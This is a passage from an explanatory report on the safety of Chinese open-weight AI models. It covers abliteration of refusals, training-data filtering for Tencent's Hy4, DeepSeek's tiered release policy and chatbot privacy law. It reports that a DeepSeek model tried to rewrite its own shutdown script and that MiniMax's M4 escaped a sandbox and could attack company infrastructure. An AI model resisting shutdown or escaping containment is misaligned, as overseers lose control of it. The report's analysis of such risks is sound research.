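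Refusal training comes later, when the developer shows the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The developer can repeat this with little effort whenever it finds a new problem, but the model still has the knowledge. A cleverly worded request may bring it out, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. One technique, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and suppresses it. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Decoder, describes this as easy to do to an open-weight model. Refusals also hinder honest users, because a victim's request to explain an attack looks much like an attacker's.

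A company can also keep the ability and offer it only to approved users. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected security specialists, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has a similar scheme for a model that finds exploitable flaws, and it trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a job. A company running such a scheme has to check applicants and monitor their use, and it will turn away some who deserve access. Others, such as a small hospital with no one to fill in the application, may never apply. The scheme fails if an approved user abuses the model or has their account stolen, and it stops working altogether if the company publishes the same weights.

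Data filtering, which Tencent chose for Hy4, matters most for open-weight models because it is the only one of these methods that changes what the model has learned.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent opened Hy4 as a service on November 4, 2026. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company said it had stripped the training data of material on exploit development (turning a flaw into a working attack), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

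Tencent kept the security material it considers defensive, such as work on finding and helping to repair flaws. According to its press release, Tencent did this while prioritizing proof-of-concept work within that material, meaning small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Programmers often want such a demonstration before they stop other work to make a repair, but it can also be the first step towards an attack.

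The Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Reuters, wrote that Tencent's safety specialists tested the finished Hy4 model and found no sign of a heightened risk that it would help people hack programs or get around defences. They also found that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Tencent put Hy4's biological abilities well below the high-risk thresholds, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). These findings are reassuring but general, and to judge them an outsider needs to know where Tencent set its thresholds, what tools the testers gave the model and how many attempts it had.

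Tencent then released the weights on November 20, with a system card describing how it tested the model, what it found and which risks it knows about. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), the release included the pretrained base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. A base model has normally had little or no refusal training, so its safety depends almost entirely on filtering. Tencent also supplied resources for retraining Hy4, under a licence that lets anyone modify it, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

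Hy4's general abilities make its safety harder to judge. Tencent trained it to use a command line, operate programs and work through long tasks, all of which an agent needs to break into a network. Tencent also used Hy4 to help build HyCell, a model of single cells for biologists. *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for the preview version, claims progress in molecular dynamics. Hy4 may give poor guidance on weapons, but Tencent presents it as a capable scientific assistant. The preview's weights were already public, so if Tencent kept any of the preview's abilities out of the final model, people who downloaded the preview still have them.

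Tencent advertised safeguards for hacking and biology, but its press release also describes Hy4 as entering a new stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI. Tencent used Hy4 to optimise its systems for training smaller models. The Shanghai laboratory lists uncontrolled AI research among its seven dangers, and tests for hacking or biology would not measure it. Tencent's engineers may well supervise this work closely, but people who download the model can have it do similar work unsupervised.

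### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had set the example on October 24, eleven days before Hy4 appeared. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company also promoted the model's stronger programming and financial research. Improving a model's programming while weakening its hacking is difficult because attacks on software are also programs.

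AISI found that K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, which gives reason to doubt how much Moonshot's limits achieved. An unrestricted K3.1 Pro might have done much better. Or the limits might cover specialised skills, such as writing attacks on browsers, while the simulated networks mainly test patience and ordinary knowledge of computers. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell which explanation is right without results for an otherwise identical model that lacks the limits.

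### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax was more open about what it had found. Its flagship model M4, from December 2026, has 2.7 trillion parameters. Ma reports in the state newspaper Global Times what the company found during tests and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. M4 broke some modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. It also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software.

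M4 could also combine several flaws to escape a sandbox, an isolated space for running risky programs, and gain greater control over outside machines. It could attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its systems. Ma did not make clear whether staff had asked M4 to attack them.

These results come from MiniMax, which benefits if customers think M4 is powerful. The encryption result may also sound more alarming than it is, because academics propose many peer-reviewed schemes that no bank or browser ever uses. Breaking some of them doesn't mean M4 can read people's messages. The flaws in open-source software are a more practical danger, because companies around the world run it.

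MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a limited set of compliant research institutions in China. This lets some Chinese defenders use the full model while MiniMax keeps track of who has it. Defenders elsewhere do not get access, even if they maintain the open-source programs in which M4 found flaws. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos. If the restrictions on the public version are filters on MiniMax's servers, they will not apply to copies that people run themselves once the model's weights are public.

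### Experiments on filtered training data

Experiments can partly test whether Tencent's method still works once a model is published. In the best-known one, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from ordinary data. For others, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on such text.

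The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed knowledge after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few dozen steps. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. These results are strong evidence that a developer can lastingly keep some knowledge out of a model.

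Two other experiments support the result, though they also show that the outcome can vary a lot. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from training data. This cut a model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual words instead of whole documents. In their largest models, the effect on medical text was like training with 7,000 times less computing power, and filtering worked better as the models grew. But those models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, while Hy4 has 770 billion.

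*Deep Ignorance* also found a serious weakness in the filtered models, which could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Hy4 can take in about a million tokens at once, so a user could give it many hacking manuals without retraining it. Tencent also trained it specifically to search for up-to-date information and combine sources.

Retraining would also be affordable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and Hy4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack would therefore require about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or some 60 hours on one modern AI chip at 400 trillion operations a second. In practice, an attacker would need many chips, because Hy4's weights do not fit on one, and would waste some of their capacity. A small criminal group could still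 afford this, so filtering will protect Hy4 only if the missing skill is hard to restore.

### Separating hacking from programming

These experiments removed knowledge of biology, medicine and weapons, much of which is factual. A model that has never read how to carry out a laboratory procedure can't easily work it out from unrelated text. Hacking relies much more on general skill. A good programmer who has never read a hacking manual can still notice that a program fails to check the length of its input and write code that exploits the mistake.

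GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which started from published patches, show the overlap between programming and hacking. Reading patches is ordinary work for a programmer, and no filter could remove examples of it from the training data without ruining the model for its main customers. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, since a model rewarded for solving hard technical tasks can discover methods that weren't in its training data. MiniMax saw some of M4's abilities during this kind of training, though that doesn't prove they arose without any hacking material.

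Filtering could still make attacks harder. Building a reliable exploit often requires obscure knowledge about how a particular program arranges its memory, and a model without that knowledge may need more attempts or a more skilled user. The evidence suggests that filtering can make a model worse at hacking but can't make it harmless if it is good at programming. A good test would be to train two versions of a large model, one with the offensive material and one without, and then let skilled attackers retrain both. Tencent has the data and the computers to do this.

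### What defenders keep

Developers reply that the limits leave the useful abilities in place, since Hy4 can still look for flaws and help fix them, which most companies need far more than the ability to attack. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, argues for a mix of open and closed models so that more people can use AI for defence. His main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which he says safety filters stopped American closed models such as Claude from analysing the attacker's commands, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to interpret its logs. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models hurts people trying to secure software.

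The incident is good evidence against blunt refusals, but it doesn't show that Hy4 would satisfy defenders. To understand an attack, analysts often have to take apart the attacker's program. This is reverse engineering, which Tencent filtered out. Defenders also do penetration testing. Hy4 may have kept enough of these skills through its general programming ability, but then attackers can use them too.

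Finding flaws is also useful to both attackers and defenders. An attacker could use Hy4 to look for a flaw, then use a less restricted model to exploit it. As long as a comparable model without such limits is free to download, one company's caution mostly inconveniences its own users. Yao seems to recognise this, since he calls on the whole industry to proceed carefully and points out that Chinese models are not far behind American ones.

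He is more worried about biology because he thinks attack and defence are harder to separate there than in cybersecurity. He expects AI to reach a critical threshold in biology soon, which could speed up drug discovery but also create risks of bioweapons and new pandemics. Filtering should work better in biology, because more of the danger lies in specific knowledge. But it would also deprive honest users of more knowledge they need, since vaccine researchers have to understand how a virus spreads and evades the immune system, as does anyone trying to make it more dangerous.

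## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A developer that has tested a model and limited its abilities still has to decide who may have it. It can shut down a hosted service within minutes if something goes wrong, but it can't take back published weights. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of the rules it uses for this decision, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it is China's first policy on advanced AI risks written specifically for open weights.

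### Two kinds of mistake

A developer that wrongly holds back a harmless model can publish it a month later, having lost a month of attention, but one that publishes a dangerous model can do very little to correct the mistake. Cheung and Wang point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. Developers therefore have a good reason to wait whenever more testing might change their decision. But a firm like Moonshot releases a major model about every three months, so a one-month delay takes up a large part of the time a model spends as the firm's best.

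The decision is harder still because a provider can use a filter to cover a known weakness in a hosted service, but downloaded weights have to be safe without one. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also has to consider what people may invent later. Better tools, like Tencent's Atuin agents, can make a model more dangerous after its release without any change to its weights.

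One partial remedy is to host a model for a while before publishing it. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and uploaded the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Eleven days are enough for users to find some jailbreaks and odd behaviour. They are less useful if the firm has already promised a date for the weights, because a cancellation would then be embarrassing. K3 also had a weakness that a longer wait might have exposed. American and British government testers found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

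### What DeepSeek assesses

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the company's definition of loss of control includes self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and building or improving AI systems without human direction.

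In each area, the evaluators first establish what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the protections available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that does it readily.

That distinction is more useful for some risks than for others. If a downloaded model tends to refuse to write malicious software, an attacker can train it to comply, so its refusals are little evidence that it won't be used in cyberattacks. The risk of losing control of a model comes mostly from ordinary users who run it without modifying it, so the model's own tendencies matter a great deal.

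DeepSeek turns off the guardrails of its hosted service when it tests any model it may publish. These tests show how the model behaves for someone who downloads it and changes nothing. An attacker would also remove the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights, so testers who want to know the worst case have to remove them too.

The evaluators then combine the test results with a model of how harm could happen to estimate its likelihood and severity. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists five things they must record: severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. The marginal contribution is the danger that this release adds to what people can already download. The cumulative contribution is presumably the danger built up over many releases.

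### Three tiers in each area

DeepSeek assigns each candidate model to a tier by comparing it with two groups of reference models. The first group contains the strongest models that anyone can download. The second contains the world's leading closed models, which people can use only through a controlled interface and which are mainly American for now.

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
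|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict protections, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

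In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how close the model's remaining risk is to a level the company considers unacceptable. It takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. For L2 models, it prioritizes protections that still work after release, such as filtered training data.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for the app isn't automatically safe enough to download. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company won't go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that it can pause the release, use a different version of the model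 or remove the dangerous ability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The rules of April 2026 required AI companies to set up such committees, so DeepSeek has probably given a more specific job to a committee it needed by law.

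After publication, DeepSeek relies on weaker tools. It monitors public reports and research about its models and accepts complaints through a published contact. Its licence and terms of use are supposed to prohibit the harms in all four areas. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost any use, so the prohibitions would need to be in separate terms, and criminals would ignore them either way.

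### A model that is dangerous in one area

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model in three areas but matches the leading closed models in cyberattack ability. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 80 | L3 |
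| Chemical and biological harm | 50 | 70 | 40 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 30 | L1 |

The new model averages about 51, compared with about 54 for the best open-weight model. A policy based on overall rank would have put the new model in L1 and let DeepSeek publish it after the normal assessment. This is a good reason to judge each area separately.

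DeepSeek could offer this model as a hosted service if tests with the guardrails on showed an acceptable risk in all four areas. For example, it could block requests for working attacks and suspend users who kept making them.

DeepSeek can't publish only the harmless part of a model, so the L3 rating for cyberattacks applies to all the weights, whatever the other three ratings are. DeepSeek may publish them only if the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the committee agrees. For example, if the red line were at 90 and the testers thought better tools could raise the model's score from 80 to 86, the margin would be four points. There would be no margin if they thought the score could reach 92.

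DeepSeek could also try to reduce the model's hacking ability. If retraining lowered the score to 70, the model would be in L2 for cyberattacks, and at 55 it would be in L1. The testers would have to check that downloaders couldn't easily restore the lost ability, for example by raising the score from 55 back to 80 with a few days of training.

Finally, DeepSeek could wait. If the best open-weight model reached 82 the following summer, DeepSeek's unchanged model, with its score of 80, would be in L1.

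### How the bar can rise

The lower reference point rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model. In a hypothetical case, two rivals, A and B, both follow DeepSeek's rules exactly. The best open-weight model scores 60 for hacking at the start, and the leading closed models stay at 100.

| Release | Firm | New model's score | Best open-weight score before release | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
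| 1 | A | 64 | 60 | L2 |
| 2 | B | 68 | 64 | L2 |
| 3 | A | 72 | 68 | L2 |
| 4 | B | 76 | 72 | L2 |
| 5 | A | 75 | 76 | L1 |

In each of the first four releases, firm A carries out its red-line analysis, notes that its model scores only four points higher than one people can already download, and gets its committee's approval. By the fifth release, nobody has broken a rule, but the firm no longer needs a red-line analysis for a model that scores 15 points higher than any model available at the start.

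The small steps can also add up to a large drop in the cost of an attack. GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000. If each new model made such an attack 10% cheaper than the last, every release would look like a minor change, but after ten releases the price would be about $350. DeepSeek's evaluators could notice this if they took the total change across releases as seriously as the change from each one.

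A developer can reasonably argue that the bar for publishing weights should move as stronger models become available. If a stronger model is already free, withholding a weaker one stops few attackers, because they will use the stronger one. This argument is good but incomplete, because a weaker model may be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to retrain, so criminals who couldn't manage the larger one could use it.

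Fixed red lines would stop the two rivals. If the line were at 70, firm A could not publish the model that scores 72, no matter how close firm B had already come. But this works only if the line applies to every model, and DeepSeek's additional red-line analysis starts at L2. If a third company with no red lines published a model that scored 80, models from A and B that scored 79 would fall into L1 and skip the analysis. They would still go through the normal assessment, in which DeepSeek could find the risk unacceptable. It would be safer to compare L1 models with the red lines too.

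The red lines also have to stay fixed. DeepSeek uses the latest research in its red-line analysis, which is sensible because researchers learn more about what makes an attack possible. But a company under pressure to release a model could also cite new research to justify moving a line that the model had just crossed.

The upper reference point also moves. A developer several months behind the leaders will rarely match them in any area, so L3 will rarely apply to its models and most of its difficult decisions will concern L2. A model with the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos 5 might have been in L3 in June 2026. After Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi would be in L1.

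The closed models are also hard to measure accurately, because their guardrails may cause them to refuse many of the test questions, which would make them look weaker than they are. That error would be on the cautious side, because it would lower the score at which a DeepSeek model enters L3.

### Margins that outsiders can't see

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. Judgement has some advantages. A company with a fixed limit may be tempted to measure in a way that puts the result just below it. Experts can also take into account that a test was too easy or that a new attack tool is about to appear.

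Developers also have a decent reason to keep some of the analysis private. A detailed account of how close a model came to guiding a weapons project, and where it failed, could help someone work out the missing steps.

DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose release. The card must confirm that the company completed the assessment, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for publication. This is more than many developers offer, and it lets a reader check whether the reasons fit the results. But an outsider still can't tell whether the margin is twenty points or one. 程 calls quantifying the margin one of the policy's real tests.

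The people who judge the margin also work for the company. If each of the seven teams sent one member to the committee, the safety team would have one seat in seven, alongside people from product and operations who want something to launch. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has separated the teams that evaluate models from the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder to pressure a tester. 刘 doubts that companies will keep strictly to self-imposed safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is days old, and the company has not yet used it to hold back a model it badly wanted to publish.

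### The case for publishing

DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, arguing in its policy that open release speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal activity and repeat an experiment years later, knowing that the model hasn't changed. Someone who uses a model through an API sees only its answers, and the developer can replace the model overnight.

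Open weights also help defenders, as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, argues, citing the Hugging Face incident. A company under attack may also prefer a local model because its logs may contain passwords and customers' names, and it may not want to send them to another firm while the attacker is still in its network.

Banks, government offices, armed forces and others with confidential data can also run a downloaded model on machines with no internet connection and retrain it on secret material. Cheung and Wang consider this central to Beijing's support for open weights. With a foreign closed model, data leaves the country and the provider can cut off service at any time. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in China, but its provider could still cut users off.

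Having a model's weights reduces users' dependence on a few AI companies but doesn't end it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free Chinese models with Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms and argues that China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them. Some Chinese scholars see an opportunity in this. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept the technical standards that come with them. A ministry that builds its services on Qwen and rents Alibaba's servers to run them has exchanged one supplier for another, but it can move the model to other servers, which it couldn't do with a closed model.

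Cost also limits the benefits of publishing weights. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. A large bank can pay for this, but a small hospital will probably use a smaller model or a hosted service.

### The case for holding back

The main argument for restricting access to weights is that a developer's mistake puts everyone else at permanent risk. People who never use AI can lose money to a criminal who does, and the developer cannot warn the victims or stop the next attack.

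This argument is stronger for biology, because software companies can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can do the same for human immune systems. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose work Cheung and Wang describe, wants the government to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The part about biology seems workable, but the part about vulnerabilities would apply to almost every good programming model, including Tencent's Hy4.

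A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced models makes little difference, because most people can't run such large models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which can, already has stronger ones. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but much weaker for crime, since a gang doesn't need national resources to rob a company. It doesn't need its own hardware either, because outside firms host open-weight models and sell access to them. Those firms could add their own guardrails, but a gang could use any firm that didn't.

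Publishing a model's weights adds the most danger when the model has a dangerous ability that only closed models with good guardrails had before. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a small number of models in a few areas. Most of the benefits of openness don't depend on those abilities. For example, a hospital that wants to summarise patients' records privately doesn't need a model that can exploit vulnerabilities in Firefox.

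Delaying publication can help even when a firm plans to publish the weights eventually. Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Mythos, so they had months to strengthen their defences before open-weight models caught up.

### Warnings and commercial interests

Some people suspect that American companies exaggerate the danger of powerful models because it helps their business. Yicai, the Chinese business outlet for which 刘 writes, asked in a November 2026 headline whether American talk of models too strong to release was a warning or marketing. The suspicion is understandable because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot offer cheaper ones that customers can alter and run themselves. A ban on open weights would remove these competitors, and describing a model as frighteningly capable also helps a company advertise it.

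OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic, as a precaution, postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. These delays set the companies back, but they may also be good publicity, so they don't settle what the companies believe.

Much of the evidence of danger comes from organizations that don't sell closed models. Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI ran the attacks on Firefox, and MiniMax, a Chinese company, reported what its own model M4 could do. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claims about its models, but it doesn't justify dismissing a danger that others have measured.

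Chinese firms also have commercial reasons for openness. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 changed its leaders' minds. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that publishing a model could make a firm famous and still bring in business. Li also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service. Openness also helps firms that are short of chips, because other companies can run their models for them.

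Companies with their own cloud have different incentives. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, which Webster attributes mainly to business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing its largest models, while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. So when a Chinese firm withholds a model, outsiders can't assume that safety was the reason. DeepSeek's promise to explain its decisions in model cards applies to the models it releases, so it may withhold others without explanation.

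### What Beijing wants

The government could take the decision away from the companies. In July 2026, analysts told Shen that new regulation might be close. Later that month, on July 17, Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) describes the speech as Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far.

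In the first of his four observations, Xi called for openness and encouraged open source. In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security, probably a criticism of American restrictions on Chinese technology. Near the end, he called for better measures against loss of control.

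The line about open source is too vague to be read confidently as a promise that Chinese firms will go on publishing their models, though many observers took it as one. Officials used the same phrase in a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Chinese has no common separate term for open weights, and the state news agency Xinhua used "open source" for chip designs in March 2026, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Beijing could restrict models later and still say it supports open source.

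Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, reads the speech as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. He argues that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and so must have found the risk acceptable. He expects them to step in only when risks that nobody can reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

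He doesn't think political dissent will change minds in Beijing. People in China go online under their real identities and close surveillance, so anyone who used a model to organise opposition would probably be traceable. A major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model seems more likely to change minds, as does proof that a model helped someone create a dangerous pathogen. Even then, officials might require filtered training data instead of banning the publication of weights. They also have some warning because China is behind the Americans.

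Cheung and Wang believe Beijing is moving towards "tiered governance", in which companies may publish basic models freely, need a security review for advanced ones and must keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The scholar Chen Bing proposed three such tiers at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026. Companies would file ordinary open-source technology with regulators, advanced technology would face export controls and security assessments, and technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed. DeepSeek's tiers are similar, so the company may be preparing for rules it expects. But Chen's plan is only a proposal, and Webster's more cautious reading fits the evidence better.

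China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast describes the talks as being about export controls, which exist mainly to keep valuable technology at home rather than to prevent misuse. But a real limit on exporting open weights would have to be a limit on publishing them, because anyone abroad can get a file that is freely available to the whole Chinese public.

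China has joined an international statement on open-source AI that leaves its options open. On July 23, 2026, ministers from APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States, met in Chengdu and backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). They also called for respect for data protection and intellectual property. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase "strong security assurance" helps governments that are hesitant about open models but want to test and use them. A government could cite the statement to justify either approving a Chinese model or rejecting one for lack of assurance.

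In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. By AISI's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was as capable as Mythos in at least some kinds of hacking, and officials did not stop Moonshot from publishing its weights. They may have been satisfied with Moonshot's limits on the model, or they may accept more risk than many foreign observers expected.

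## Protecting users' data

DeepSeek sends what users type or paste, such as a question about a lump on their neck or a contract from work, to a server in China, where it may stay for as long as they have an account.

### The path of a message

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, applies from the moment an app collects a message. The company must have a clear purpose, collect only what that purpose requires and tell users what it is doing. It usually needs their consent, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) lists several exceptions in the law, including emergencies, legal duties and processing needed to carry out a contract. The contract exception matters most for chatbots, because a company can't answer a message without processing it.

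Chinese AI apps collect more than users' messages. DeepSeek also records IP addresses and device identifiers (DeepSeek, 2026). Alibaba's Qianwen Zhixue, a study app in the Qwen family, lets students photograph their homework. The app's policy requires people who log in through another service to give a phone number before they use the AI chat, a requirement Alibaba attributes to China's law against telecom fraud and the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. Kimi can collect a user's voiceprint and exact location if the user turns on the features that need them.

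The PIPL classifies voiceprints, locations and health details as sensitive, and a company that relies on consent to process them must ask for that consent separately. DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive information, which is unrealistic for a chatbot that people consult about their illnesses. An agent that can open files and read messages may collect still more of this information.

DeepSeek stores user data in China wherever the user lives. Alibaba stores data it collects in China on servers there and generally asks for separate consent before sending it abroad. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) requires that consent and, for larger transfers, further steps such as a government security assessment. These rules restrict the transfer of data out of China, but they don't stop a Chinese company from bringing foreign users' data in. The PIPL also protects foreigners whose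 data a company processes in China, though a user abroad would find it hard to enforce those rights there.

Several groups of people may be able to read a stored message. DeepSeek shares personal data with contractors and with other companies in its group, which may use it for purposes that include security and model training. Under the PIPL, a contractor may use the data only as agreed. In its rules on children's data, Alibaba promises to give staff only the access their work requires and to log what they do with the data. DeepSeek also lets users share a conversation through a link, and warns that web crawlers may copy the conversation if the link appears in public.

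The company may then train a model on the message. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* states that DeepSeek's researchers produce the questions and answers for the later stage of training, and that a small portion may draw on what users typed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all promise to de-identify such material first. Even after names are removed, other details may still identify someone. If a message describes a lawsuit against the only dentist in a small town, neighbours will know whom it concerns.

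DeepSeek has a particular reason to be careful with users' data because it publishes its models' weights. If a model memorised a user's details during training, every downloaded copy would contain them. DeepSeek has measures to keep personal information out of its answers to other users, but any that run on its servers would not apply to downloaded copies.

Under the PIPL, a company should keep personal data only for the shortest time its purpose requires. DeepSeek keeps users' input for as long as they have an account, and may keep data longer to improve its services or defend legal claims. *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024) reports that ByteDance promised in March 2024 to keep data only "for the period necessary to provide Doubao services". ByteDance decides what is necessary, so this promise may not be stricter than DeepSeek's policy in practice.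 Alibaba warns that deleted information may remain in backups for a while.

| | DeepSeek (February 2026) | Alibaba's study app (December 2025) | Moonshot's Kimi (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users provide in a chat | Typed messages and other input | Text, voice and photos | Text, voice, images, video and files |
| Training on chats | Yes, after de-identification | Yes, after de-identification | Yes, after de-identification |
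| How to refuse training | A setting in the service | A request to the company | A request to customer service, which checks the user's identity |
| How to delete chats | In the settings | In the app, or by closing the account | By deleting past conversations |

All three companies use conversations for training unless the user opts out. DeepSeek makes opting out easiest, with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Kimi's users have to write to customer service and prove who they are, which few people will bother to do. Opting out also can't remove what a finished model has already learned.

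A company's terms can differ between products. Tencent, for example, has a general privacy policy for its cloud, but Tencent Cloud's *Token Plan Personal Edition Privacy Policy* (2026) adds terms for one AI subscription, and these take precedence where the two conflict. Alibaba and Moonshot have similar clauses. To learn what happens to a message, users therefore have to find the terms for the specific feature they are using.

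### What the state can demand

The PIPL restricts companies' use of personal data much more than the state's. Moonshot tells Kimi's users that it may process their information without their consent for national security, for criminal investigations or on instructions from government authorities. DeepSeek reserves the right to give data to law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary.

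The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies lawfully request data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies need approval under "strict" procedures, but the law doesn't require a court's approval. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese authorities' permission.

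American agencies can also demand data from American companies, but those companies can challenge a demand in an independent court, and some have. A Chinese firm has little chance of resisting its own security services, and its users would probably never learn of the demand.

### The open database

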